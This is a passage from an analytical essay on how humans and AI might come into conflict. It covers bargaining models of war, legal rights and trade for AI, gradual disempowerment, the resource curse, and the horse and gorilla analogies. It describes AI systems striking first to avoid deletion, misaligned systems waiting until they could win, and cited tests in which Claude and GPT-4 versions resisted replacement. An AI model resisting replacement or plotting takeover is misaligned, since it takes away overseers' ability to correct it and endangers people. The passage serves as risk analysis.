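Some deals would themselves shift the balance of power. For example, an AI system that accepts an off switch is much weaker from then on. An off switch also seems hard to divide, but Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible things are really commitment problems. In the one-period example, humans and AI could hold a lottery for the off switch and everything else, with a 70% chance of AI winning. On average, both sides would do as well as in a war, and they would avoid the losses from fighting. But the lottery would work only if the loser handed over the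 prize.

AI systems may be better than people at making promises that others can trust, as *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests for deals between AI systems. If an AI system could prove to us how it would behave once it was stronger, the deal in the last row of the table would become possible. But we would have to be able to check the proof, and people who could do that reliably might not have built a misaligned system.

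In *The Causes of War*, Slantchev (2005) adds the cost of keeping peace to the possible causes of war. If people had to spend heavily every year to guard against AI, a single war could look cheaper.

### Who would attack first

In the two-period example, humans start the war while they are the stronger side because they fear becoming the weaker one. AI might foresee this and strike first, even though it would probably lose.

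A weak AI system may also attack because it has little to lose. Suppose its developer plans to delete it before the second period and will give it nothing in the first. Doing nothing is then worth zero to the system, while fighting with a 30% chance of winning is worth 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5. Even with a 10% chance, fighting is worth 0.1. So an attack by an AI system wouldn't necessarily mean it expected to win.

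Waiting makes sense for a misaligned system that will still be around when its chances improve, or that expects its successors to share its goals. A system that expects its developer to replace it next month with one that has different goals would lose its chance by waiting. This complicates a common picture in which misaligned systems behave well until they are sure of victory. Karnofsky compares them to rebels who avoid hopeless attacks and wait for an opportunity to act together. He expects some warning signs, but doubts that we could rely on them to stop a takeover in time. If developers keep replacing their models, as they do now, early and unsuccessful attempts seem more likely, and people could learn from them.

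### Keeping a war limited

Most human wars stop well short of extermination. Both sides may avoid poison gas, spare civilians or treat a coastline as a boundary, often without a formal agreement. Each side holds back because it expects the other to do the same. The economist Thomas Schelling called such obvious limits focal points.

Goldstein argues that a war between humans and AI would have few limits. An AI system may have no civilians or cities, so it would gain no similar protection by sparing ours. People would also find it hard to attack AI without harming human cities, because many data centers are in or near them. A war that started over a limited dispute could then become a war for survival.

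Goldstein suggests giving AI systems a territory of their own, such as Antarctica, so that there would be a border to fight over. This might well help limit a war, but it would also give AI somewhere safe to build up its strength, and he says that this kind of shift in power makes war more likely.

### Legal rights as a way to prevent war

Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, argue that current law makes conflict more likely because it treats AI systems as their developers' property. If a developer finds that a system's goals partly differ from its own, it has strong reason to retrain or delete the system, and the police and courts will support the developer. A system with long-term goals therefore has reason to resist.

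Salib and Goldstein describe tests in which versions of Claude and GPT-4 tried to resist after learning of plans to replace them with systems that had different goals. In at least some of these tests, the models were pursuing objectives that researchers had given them. The tests are therefore better evidence that a goal can lead a model to resist replacement than that models want to survive for their own sake.

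Salib and Goldstein represent the conflict with illustrative payoffs:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The conflict between AI and humans is a prisoner's dilemma. If humans attack, AI gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and 0 by leaving them alone. If humans leave AI alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving them alone. AI therefore attacks in either case, and humans do too because they face the same payoffs. Each side gets 1,000, but would have gotten 3,000 if neither had attacked.

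The conclusion depends on the assumed order of these payoffs. In particular, Salib and Goldstein assume that attacking is better than having to defend, and that any attack aims to disempower the other side permanently, though they acknowledge that other games are possible. The table also has no option to make a deal, which is reasonable if neither side could trust the other to keep it.

Threatening AI with punishment wouldn't help, because a system that already expects its developer to delete it has nothing left to lose. A right not to be deleted seems more promising. Suppose this right forced humans to treat an obedient AI system better, so that its payoff was 1,500 and theirs was 3,500. The system would rather obey than fight for 1,000, and humans would rather have 3,500 than leave the system alone and get 3,000.

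But this peace is fragile. If the prize for attacking a peaceful opponent were 3,999 instead of 5,000, there wouldn't be enough to give AI more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000. The right also costs humans money, so AI would have reason to expect them to abolish it.

Salib and Goldstein propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations can. A contract not to overthrow humanity would be useless, because after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it. But a court could enforce a contract in which an AI system designs a vaccine in return for computing time. In their model, each such exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges each has gained 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking. Trade benefits both sides, unlike a right not to be deleted, so humans have a reason to keep allowing it.

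Some evidence from human conflicts suggests that trade makes peace more likely. In a randomized trial, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious violence. Salib and Goldstein also cite a 1999 review that found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as linking it to conflict. But there are many exceptions. For example, Germany was Russia's biggest trading partner when they went to war in 1914.

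### Whether trade would be enough

The figure of 1,667 exchanges doesn't account for the fact that an AI system may care less about later gains. If a system values each exchange 1% less than the one before, all its future exchanges together are worth only 300 to it, so no number of them can make up for the 5,000 it could get by attacking. Salib and Goldstein are therefore too optimistic when they say that allowing for this would generally just mean that peace takes more exchanges to become the better choice.

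A defender of the proposal could reply that humans and AI might make billions of exchanges a year, so the system would barely discount from one to the next. This is a fair point, but the system's choice would then depend on how much trade is worth each year. A system that discounts the future by 5% a year would need to gain about 250 a year from trade to give up a prize of 5,000, and nobody knows whether it would gain that much.

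Rights for AI also don't solve the problem in the two-period example, because they make human promises more believable, and the war started because humans couldn't rely on AI's promise. Trade can still help by giving AI more to lose. Suppose that fighting in the second period would make AI lose another 0.2 in trade. AI would then settle for 0.6 instead of 0.8, and humans could keep up to 0.4. Peace would be worth up to 1.4 to humans, more than the 1.3 they could expect from attacking, so they would have no reason to start a war.

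AI systems might use their new wealth to become powerful enough to defeat humans. Salib and Goldstein answer that whether AI could win matters less than whether it would gain more from winning than from continued trade. They would also make the rights conditional on good behavior, since a court could punish an AI system by taking its property. And they would deny AI systems any right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private.

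These limits are sensible, but they rule out much of what an ambitious AI system would want to buy. Its property would also increase its chance of winning a war, while trade would give it more to lose by fighting one. We can't tell from the model which effect would be bigger.

Even if trade becomes worth more than war, war remains possible, because the payoffs then form an assurance game in which each side will attack if it expects the other to attack. Salib and Goldstein think that granting AIs rights would also help by signaling that humans intend to cooperate. This signal is most useful before either side starts preparing for war.

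Trade protects people only while the stronger side still gains from it. Salib and Goldstein argue that AI could gain from trade with people for a long time, because people might keep a comparative advantage at some work. They imagine an AI system whose only goal is to find prime numbers. If it is short of computer chips, it may pay people to look after its servers and save its chips for mathematics, since people don't need chips to live. If it is short of energy, Salib and Goldstein accept that it would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve, because people use energy that could go to finding primes.

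## Gradual disempowerment, an argument that combines several contests

Salib and Goldstein hope that AI systems will keep the peace as long as they need something from people. Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to governments and companies, arguing that these institutions have treated people fairly well partly because they needed them to operate. A government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars. A factory needs workers, and a film studio needs an audience. If machines take over most of these roles, institutions can manage without people and may have much less reason to listen to them.

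Gradual disempowerment doesn't require any AI system to seek power. The dishwasher maker dropped its translator only to get cheaper manuals. Kulveit and colleagues ask what happens once employers, ministries and armies have made the same kind of decision about nearly everybody.

"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two ways in which people keep institutions on their side. One is deliberate, such as voting a government out or buying from another company. The other comes from institutions' reliance on human workers, and is easy to overlook because nobody has to intend it. Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, and clerks may delay a cruel order, so rulers avoid giving orders that too many people would hate to carry out. Replacing these workers with machines could remove that restraint even if election laws stayed the same.

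### The premises

The paper makes six claims. Sorted by the contests they rely on, they come to five premises:

| Premise | What it relies on |
|---|---|
| 1. AI becomes better or cheaper than people at nearly all work, including managing, governing and making culture. | Labor competition |
| 2. Firms and states that hand this work to AI gain on those that don't, so nearly all of them do it. | Competition between adopters |
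| 3. People's influence over institutions depends largely on those institutions needing them. | A claim about politics |
| 4. People who lose influence over one institution can't use another to get it back. | A claim about how institutions affect one another |
| 5. The loss is permanent. | Premises 3 and 4 continuing to hold |

If all five are true, humanity ends up disempowered. The table doesn't include natural selection or strategic conflict. Resource competition may become part of the argument at the end, because Kulveit and colleagues think people with no influence might eventually be unable to keep themselves alive.

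The first premise resembles Restrepo's result that labor's share of income tends to zero, and the second extends the pressure on firms to drop human review. A made-up budget shows how the third, a bridging premise, is supposed to work. Suppose a government spends 100 a year and gets 60 of it by taxing wages. If half of all workers go on strike for a year, it loses 30% of its budget. Then AI makes the country much richer, and the government spends 500, of which 5 comes from taxing wages. The same strike would now cost it 0.5% of its budget. The government can now afford to be far more generous, but it has much less to fear from workers.

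The fourth premise is that money, politics and culture form a feedback loop. Companies that make their money from AI can spend it on lobbying for laws that let them automate more, and on advertising that makes people comfortable with the result. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) notes that Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the tobacco industry, whose profits also bought influence over politics and culture. Voters who get most of their news, entertainment and companionship from machines may then be less inclined to vote for a change of course, which lets the companies grow further.

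*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that this spiral starts with culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It says recommendation algorithms have already shifted elections and eroded trust in institutions, but the work it cites for this is from 2014, too early to be evidence about most of what social media has done since. Tobacco is a mixed precedent for the spiral. The industry delayed regulation for decades, but governments eventually taxed cigarettes heavily and banned most of the advertising, so people who had lost ground in one institution did use another to recover it.

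### Does influence depend on being needed?

Suppose AI does every job in a country, but every adult still has a vote that officials respect and an equal share in a fund that owns the data centers. People have lost the labor competition completely, yet they could still vote to slow automation down, dismiss the fund's managers or reserve some jobs for humans. Losing all work therefore doesn't by itself disempower people. Anyone arguing that it leads to a loss of control has to show that votes and property stop protecting people who are no longer needed.

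Retired people look like a counterexample, since most do no paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in states that still depend on workers and soldiers, most of whom have parents and expect to grow old. No democracy has yet had to survive in a country that needs hardly any workers or soldiers.

The premise is also incomplete, because being needed gives people influence only if they can withhold what the other side needs, for example by striking, emigrating or refusing to fight. Slave owners and feudal lords depended heavily on the people who worked for them, but those people had very little say in anything.

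*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) gives an example from ancient warfare. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite in chariots could have weapons made from it, and they dominated the battlefield. Ironworking later made it possible to arm a large part of the population, after which power spread and economic inequality fell. This fits the premise well, but there have been few changes on that scale, and each came with many other changes.

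People could also keep the vote but lose the influence it gives them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that formal authority could persist after effective influence had disappeared, even among people who were numerous and prosperous. A president who loses an election may leave office because she believes in democracy. A president who doesn't believe in it still has to leave, because too few soldiers, police officers and clerks would keep obeying her. Automated police that obeyed her personally would let her stay without their cooperation. The survival of democracy may therefore depend more on who has the authority to command such machines than on the unemployment rate.

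### What oil has done to democracy

The nearest thing to a test of the third premise is research on "rentier states", which get most of their income from a resource such as oil and so depend less on taxing their citizens. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) is an early statistical study of whether this makes them less democratic, and hundreds of others have followed.

The review *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) finds strong evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments survive. Since 1960, no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico has successfully become democratic. An analysis that pooled 246 estimates from 29 studies also found that oil had a negative effect on democracy.

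The best-known dissent is *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2008). Haber and Menaldo looked at how each country changed as it came to depend more or less on its resources, because comparing countries such as Saudi Arabia and Sweden, which differ in far more than oil, can mislead. They found no link between resource dependence and weaker democracy. The 2011 version used data going back to 1800.

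Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed those data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, dictatorships without significant oil became democratic more than twice as often as those with it, and five times as often if only larger producers count as oil states. Andersen and Ross think the gap opened because governments began to get more of the oil profits. Foreign companies had kept most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments seized the industry or forced better terms.

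Some of the best evidence comes from countries whose oil was running out. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, studied 36 countries whose production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. Many countries were becoming more democratic anyway, but after 15 years these countries' democracy scores had also risen by about 9 percentage points relative to the general trend in the sample. Government revenue started to fall about a year after the peak, and protests for democracy became more common.

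Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil "Rents" and Political Development*, write that researchers are perhaps further from a consensus about oil's political effects than they were a decade or more earlier. Swenson and Schmoll, in *Ballots over Barrels*, find that Guyana's huge oil discovery hasn't fundamentally transformed its politics, though the money has been flowing for only a few years. Some studies of countries that were already democracies find that oil makes them more stable, others find no such effect, and a smaller group described by Ross finds that it helps rich democracies with strong institutions and harms poorer ones. There is therefore good evidence that oil money keeps dictators in power, but only weak evidence that it turns democracies into dictatorships.

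It is also unclear how much of oil's effect on democracy comes from rulers not needing taxpayers. Ross describes a field experiment in which 1,863 Indonesian villagers took part in an exercise about public money. Those in the "taxation" group became more likely to monitor their officials, while those in the "windfall" group did not. This supports Kulveit and colleagues' mechanism, though the effect is on citizens, who watch officials more closely when the money is theirs. But oil also lets a ruler buy support and pay the army well. Such a ruler still needs people's support, and his country is less democratic because he can afford to buy it.

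People can have little influence without being poor. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes a comparison by the political scientists Eibl and Hertog between Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person, a little over $8,000 a year. Oman's ruler spent heavily on public services, and deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's circle kept the money, and the death rate fell only from 263 to 109. The same autocrat ruled Oman throughout, so Omanis got hospitals but no say in how they were governed. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) misses this distinction when it lists Saudi Arabia and Oman among states where most citizens live in abject poverty.

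### If the money comes from AI

Drago and Laine call their version of the problem the "intelligence curse", and they expect it to be worse than the oil curse. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and army, but AI could replace those people too. Oil also runs out, which gives a sensible ruler a reason to educate people for what comes next. According to Eibl and Hertog, several Gulf monarchies built welfare states because they feared revolt, but a government with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones might not fear one.

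The first two differences seem right, and the second undermines the most hopeful finding about oil, which is that countries became more democratic when production fell. Their citizens' loss of influence wasn't permanent, but there is no reason to expect AI to run out the way oil does.

But there are reasons to expect a milder effect. Much of the money from AI is going to companies in the United States, a long-established democracy, and the evidence that windfalls damage such democracies is weak. Norway had a stable democracy and a competent civil service before it found oil. Its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen, and Norwegians still vote their governments out. AI is also more useful to ordinary people than crude oil, since they can use it to read a budget or organize a campaign.

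Private companies, rather than governments, collect the revenue from AI. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil did little harm to democracy while private companies collected the oil revenue too. This is a problem for proposals to tax AI and share out the proceeds, because a government that got most of its money that way would start to resemble an oil state after 1980. It would depend on a few AI companies instead of millions of taxpayers, and would probably listen to those companies.

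Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. They write that the curse is taking hold when other countries' figures look more like Norway's and Saudi Arabia's. But Norway has excellent government at 30%, so a similar figure elsewhere would only be a reason to check whether elections still change anything.

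### When the winners are a few people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that even the rich and powerful may eventually lose control, because competition pushes them to hand over decisions to AI too. Drago and Laine worry more about a future in which a small number of people win.

They expect companies to automate the most junior jobs first and then work upward. Suppose an AI system does a junior analyst's work for $10,000 a year. Most firms won't fire anybody at first, but they will stop hiring juniors. Better systems will then replace middle managers, and finally perhaps everyone but the top executives. Money will also become more powerful. Today a billionaire who wants a brilliant mathematician has to find one, recognize their talent and persuade them to take the job. An AI mathematician would be easy to copy and would work for anyone who paid. People who were already rich would stay on top,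 and nobody could work their way up to challenge them.

Myerson (2026), in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, has a similar worry that doesn't depend on AI doing every job. He divides workers into "networkers", who could work from home during the pandemic, and "caretakers", who had to go out and look after things in person. Nineteenth-century motors replaced muscles, but the telegraph and its successors made human brains more useful. Companies and ministries came to need huge numbers of educated people to process information, and Myerson thinks this literate middle class may have helped democracy spread. AI can replace the networkers, which could let large organizations grow even larger with fewer people directing them.

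If Myerson is right, the unemployment rate could stay low throughout. Plumbers would still have work, and some former managers would become plumbers, but hardly anyone would have a job deciding what an organization did. Myerson proposes taxing AI to subsidize human education, and strengthening the local foundations of political institutions. His history is plausible but loose. India became a democracy when most of its people were farmers who couldn't read, so a country doesn't need a large class of office workers to hold elections.

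Whether rule by a few people counts as disempowering humanity depends partly on values, because some humans would still be choosing the future even though eight billion others would have no say. Preventing such rule also requires different precautions from preventing a loss of all human control. Making AI systems more obedient would help people stay in control of them, but it would not stop a dictator and might help him.

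### Objections to the argument

One objection is that owners and voters could still direct AI systems that do what they are told. Shareholders could tell the companies in Critch's production web to spare the drinking water, and a parliament could instruct an automated ministry to serve the public. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that owners who interfere lose out to competitors. That answer is good when interfering means approving every decision, which takes time, but much weaker when it means setting the aims, because an AI system can pursue a humane aim as quickly as a ruthless one. The humane aim still costs money, for a water filter for example, but a law can make every competitor pay that cost.

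This objection holds only if owners want the right things and can tell whether they are getting them. It also doesn't apply to people who own no shares and whose government ignores them.

Governments could instead redistribute the wealth. Drago and Laine doubt that they will, partly because a country that taxes AI to support its citizens could fall behind one that doesn't. This is less worrying if AI makes the country much richer. After a tenfold rise in output, giving everyone an income equal to today's average output per person would cost a tenth of the total. Rich countries already spend about a fifth of their output on pensions, health care and other social programs, and they have survived competition with less generous rivals.

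Kulveit and colleagues have a better reply, which is that redistribution would make people depend on the state just when it needed them least. People who used to have both wages and votes would have only votes. The proposal for token taxes, which are taxes on the use of AI, therefore calls for passing them early, while governments still have a reason to. Giving people shares in AI companies might be safer than giving them benefits, because taking someone's property is usually harder than failing to raise a payment, but shares also depend on the state to enforce property rights.

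Others expect people to see the problem coming and act together. A gradual process gives people time, and they have stopped profitable industries from doing harm before. But people may welcome each step when it happens, such as a tax office using AI to answer letters within a day. Drago and Laine think AI may eventually help people coordinate, though they expect it to take over people's jobs first.

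Gradual disempowerment may also stall. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of it tend to assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Recent progress has been fast enough to make that a reasonable working assumption, but a pause of even ten years would include several elections.

Finally, people could ask AI for advice. A trustworthy assistant could warn a voter that a dull bill about automating the police would matter more in 20 years than anything else on the ballot, and millions of people could get the same warning in time. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that represent people's interests. But advice doesn't give anyone power. A person with no vote, job or property can understand exactly what is happening and be unable to stop it. Good advisers would help most in the next few years, while people still have all three, and they would help only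 if the companies that make them don't bias the advice.

### Models and measurements from 2026

Most of the new work concerns single steps of the argument. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of how firms combine people and machines, suggests that the first step needn't be gradual. Firms that mix the two reduce their human share smoothly as AI improves, but if some firms use only people and others only machines, a small improvement in AI can put all the human-only firms out of business at once. So far, the economy seems closer to the mixed case. An abrupt collapse would hurt more people sooner but be much harder for voters to ignore.

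*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. Suppose a publisher's editors let an assistant decide which books are worth printing, and their list sells better than one chosen by people. Other publishers would have to do the same. The values that guide the choice of books could then drift from what the editors believe, even though every editor still had a job.

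People may also lose the skills they would need to take control back. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) cites a study of doctors who looked for precancerous growths in the bowel. After 12 weeks with AI assistance, their detection rate without it was 21% lower than before. This is evidence that skills fade quickly, though the doctors still found most of what they used to find. In the paper's mathematical model, human skill collapses once AI capability passes about 0.85 on the model's own scale, and then recovers extremely slowly. Doing 20% of tasks without AI preserves most of the skill in the model. Nobody knows whether such a threshold exists in the real world, or where it would be.

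EconoTimes reports that an April 2026 MIT study of more than 20 companies found that workers were supervising automated systems more and doing less of the work themselves, with no consistent change in the skills they needed. It also reports a warning from Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi that people who must repeatedly approve an AI agent's actions may stop paying attention. None of this measures influence over a government or a company. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of output and its role in major corporate decisions, lawmaking and culture, but give no threshold for action and no probability or timetable for disempowerment.

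### The older argument from inferior decisions

People worried about a gradual loss of control long before 2025, but usually for a simpler reason. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* starts from the premise that AI will become much better than people at making decisions. It argues that people would therefore let AI make most decisions, and that AI could manipulate them into letting it make the others. Humans would then lose control of the future, and the future would go badly by human standards.

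In this older argument, people lose control because machines make the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues argue instead that people lose control because institutions stop needing them, which can happen even while humans make every decision, as they did in Equatorial Guinea. So the evidence about oil states doesn't support the older argument, and evidence that AI has better judgment than people doesn't support the third premise of the newer one.

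AI Impacts' main counterargument is that people already own software that far outperforms them, and it hasn't disempowered them. A saver with an index fund doesn't choose which shares it buys, but the money is hers and she can take it out. Her control depends on whether she can judge the results and withdraw.

Ajeya Cotra, quoted by AI Impacts, describes an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, with no other adult to advise him. Every candidate is charming in the interview, and he can't tell which of them would rob him. He would be just as poor a judge of character if the company needed him to sign every check. His position is better than humanity's in one respect, because he will grow up. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, argues that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require AI to become extremely powerful,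 and he thinks the case for expecting this is speculative.

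## Whether evidence about one contest carries over to another

Suppose AI takes over most office work within a year. We would learn a lot about how AI competes with humans for work, and many people would also become more afraid that AI will defeat humanity in a conflict. Either of two reasons could justify their increased fear.

Winning one contest can lead to winning another. A power company that replaces its office staff with AI may later let the AI run its power stations, and an AI system that runs power stations is better placed to win a conflict. This argument needs a premise that links the two contests, in this case that companies that give AI their office work will also give it control of their equipment.

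Or both victories could have a common cause. An AI system that can do most office work probably has a general ability to learn, plan and solve problems, which would also help it in a conflict. The lost jobs would then be evidence of the danger but would not add to it.

The two possibilities call for different precautions. If AI becomes dangerous by taking over office work, a law that reserves the work for people makes everyone safer. If general capability causes both the danger and the takeover of office work, the law protects office workers but does not reduce the danger.

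### A common cause in numbers

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will soon have general capability, meaning it can handle unfamiliar problems in most fields at least as well as skilled people do. AI then takes over most office work. She thinks general capability would make this four times as likely as a collection of narrow tools would. Her odds that AI has general capability therefore move from 1:1 to 4:1, which raises her probability from 50% to 80%.

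She also thinks the chance of strategic victory, meaning that AI fights humanity and wins, is 0.2 if AI has general capability and 0.02 if it doesn't. Her overall chance of strategic victory is therefore

before: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.11

after: 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.164

AI has won a huge victory in labor competition, and this has raised the chance that it wins a war from 11% to 16.4%. An observer should be more worried about war, but she shouldn't also multiply the odds that AI wins one by four, because that would give 33%, about twice the right answer.

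The chance of general capability rises by 0.3, and general capability raises the chance of strategic victory by 0.18, so the overall chance of strategic victory rises by 0.3 × 0.18 = 0.054. These inputs are invented, and the result depends heavily on them.

| Chance of general capability, before and after | Chance of strategic victory with it | Chance without it | Overall chance before | Overall chance after |
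|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, then 80% | 20% | 2% | 11% | 16.4% |
| 50%, then 80% | 60% | 2% | 31% | 48.4% |
| 50%, then 80% | 4% | 2% | 3% | 3.6% |
| 90%, then 95% | 20% | 2% | 18.2% | 19.1% |

So two people can agree about what has happened to office work and disagree about what it implies for AI risk. That evidence should alarm someone who expects capable AI systems to fight us and the more capable side to win. It should hardly change the mind of someone who thinks such systems would rarely have a reason to fight, or of someone who was already 90% sure that general capability was coming, however frightened they were to begin with.

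Any estimate of the chance of strategic victory has to account for motive as well as ability. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) points out that constraining a powerful agent is an old problem, and uses standard economics to model a superintelligence that wants to acquire things but stops short of taking everything. If AI systems behave this way, general capability matters less than the 60% in the table suggests.

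The calculation also assumes that AI's performance in office work gives her evidence about conflict only because it is evidence of general capability. If power companies do hand over their power stations, success in office work would also help AI win a conflict, which raises the chance further.

### Horses lost their work, then their numbers

Horses are the usual example of losing one contest and then another. *You are not a horse* (Albrecht, 2026) puts the American horse population at 4.3 million in 1840 and 27.3 million in 1920. According to *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001), the number of horses and mules on farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and fell below 3 million by 1960.

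For a long time, machines were good for horses. *Learning more from horse employment history* explains that a horse could pull 50 times as much towing a canal boat as it could pulling a cart. When trains began to run between Liverpool and Manchester, the number of daily coaches fell from 29 to one within three years. Yet the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901, because people and goods still had to get to and from the stations. In 1915 a tractor company's sales booklet still assured farmers that they would always need some horses for light jobs, a claim that the record of the previous century supported.

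After horses lost their work, their numbers fell because owners bred fewer of them. The real price of a grown horse fell by more than half between 1915 and 1925. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that a permanent 10% fall in that price, relative to the cost of raising a colt, reduced the breeding rate by about 7 to 9%. Breeders could cut back quickly because they decided which horses reproduced. In 1920, the country had over 8 million geldings (castrated males) and only 129,000 stallions.

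Most of the unwanted animals grew old. The average age of farm horses and mules rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12.5 in 1935. In 1940, inspected slaughterhouses killed 6% of those that disappeared from farms. By 1956 the figure was about 49%, and most of the meat was fed to dogs and cats (Csorba, *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, 1959).

Horses also lost land. A grown farm horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year. American horses and mules took up 93 million acres of cropland in 1915 and 5 million in 1960, and farmers used the difference to feed people and grow fiber. The historian Lowenstein, of the Hoover Institution, thinks this is what people should fear from AI. A creature that is no longer useful still takes up food and land that could be used for something else. Many people were fond of horses, but not fond enough to set aside that much land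 for them forever. Lowenstein argues that an AI system with its own goals would face the same incentive, even if it had nothing against us.

People's fondness for horses did eventually help sustain the animals' numbers. By 1999 the United States had 5.3 million horses and similar animals, almost all kept for recreation, and the number on farms was higher than in 1960. This is some comfort if AI systems are fond of people, though the 1999 total was still about four-fifths below the peak.

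In the case of horses, the bridging premise is that the loser has an owner who controls its breeding and feeds it only while it is worth feeding. Unlike almost every horse, almost no human is in that position. People don't ask an employer for permission to have children, and many own the land they live on. RethinkX's *What do you mean by this time we are the horses* expects robots and AI to outcompete human labor, but says the analogy is only about a factor of production. On this view, we may lose our jobs as horses did, but nobody will slaughter us.

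Lowenstein could reply that the analogy is about a future in which AI systems control the land, whoever legally owns it. That would put people in the position of horses. But then the argument assumes that people have already lost control of the land, and the history of the tractor gives no reason to expect them to lose it.

### Would people at least keep their work?

In *AGI will not make labor worthless*, Tabarrok gives three reasons why workers should do better than horses.

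One reason the case of horses may not carry over to people is that people and AI are far from perfect substitutes. In Tabarrok's view, engines were better than horses by about the same factor at everything, so horses had nothing to specialize in. AI may be a thousand times better than a person at one job and only twice as good at another. People can then do the second job and leave AI free for the first.

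The history of tractors gives little support to the idea that evidence about one contest carries over to another. Early tractors could plow but couldn't weed between growing crops, so many farmers needed both tractors and horses. Engineers removed the horse's advantages one at a time, with general-purpose tractors that could work among row crops and rubber tires that made hauling practical. In 1940, 53% of farms in a census sample still had horses or mules and no tractor.

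An advantage that varies by task doesn't guarantee the weaker competitor a job. *Learning more from horse employment history* gives an example in which a horse can plow 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton moved one mile), while a tractor can plow 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse has the comparative advantage in plowing, where the tractor's lead is smaller. If the horse plows an acre, the tractor can haul an extra 10 ton-miles. But if that hauling earns less than the horse costs to keep, the farmer is better off without the horse.

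Tabarrok also points out that people, unlike horses, can use new technology. This is why farmers benefited from the machines that replaced their horses. The ability to use machines protects workers as long as adding a person to a machine increases output by enough to cover the person's wage. The argument about AGI is about whether that will stay true.

The third reason is that people own AI and will spend some of the proceeds on things that other people make, whereas horses owned and bought nothing. Albrecht argues that demand for human labor would fall to zero only if every dollar anyone spent went to something that no person had helped to make, ship, sell or clean up after. If AI takes over 85% of the economy and at least 30% of spending on the rest goes to workers, labor's share of income is at least 4.5% (0.15 × 0.30). That could be a lot of money in a much richer economy.

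Albrecht's argument is plausible, since people have spent more on services as they got richer, and services tend to employ many people. The main reply comes from Philip Trammell, whom Albrecht quotes. Original Coca-Cola once had half the soda market and now has less than 20%, mostly because there are so many other drinks. If AI keeps inventing new things to buy, human services could shrink as a share of spending in the same way, even if people still like them.

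Requiring demand to fall to zero is also a problem because demand for horses never did. Csorba found that about a third of American farms still used horses or mules for at least one day's work in 1956, so by Albrecht's standard, even horses didn't suffer "the horse outcome." Horses declined because most of their work no longer paid for their upkeep, which can happen long before demand reaches zero.

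### Gorillas never had jobs

Farmers have cleared much of the gorillas' forest and hunters have killed many gorillas, though gorillas never competed with humans for jobs. Envisioning's *Gorilla Problem* credits the AI researcher Stuart Russell with popularizing the comparison between gorillas' position and the one humans might be in if AI became much more intelligent than us.

The case shows that a species can lose land and safety without first losing its work. So even a very good reason to expect full employment to continue is little evidence about whether AI will take land from people.

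Whether gorillas are evidence for a common cause depends on what gave humans their advantage. Grace doubts that the intelligence of individual humans explains much of it, though many people would say it does. In Grace's example, Alice is a genius in the Stone Age who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob, an average American today, can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob is powerful because millions of people have shared and accumulated discoveries, and because he can trade with strangers. The Manhattan Project needed about 100,000 people for several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann on the staff.

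If Grace is right, an AI system slightly smarter than any human shouldn't be able to build better weapons than a whole country can. But she thinks AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing what humanity knows and at working together, so they could still end up ahead. They may not have the same access to society, though. A person can buy a drink partly because they have a bank account and legal rights, and people can choose not to give those to AI.

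Gorillas also had no influence over what humans were like, whereas AI developers have a lot of influence over what AI is like, even if they can't yet control it reliably. The comparison is therefore a poor guide to what goals AI systems will have, whatever it suggests about what they could do.

### Rabbits and viruses

In the ecological model, a winner doesn't need to be intelligent. The smallpox virus can't think, but it killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century. Rabbits brought from Europe overran much of Australia. Grace and Young use them to illustrate how competition can produce an outcome that none of the competitors would choose, since the rabbits multiplied until the government intervened, which was bad for the rabbits too.

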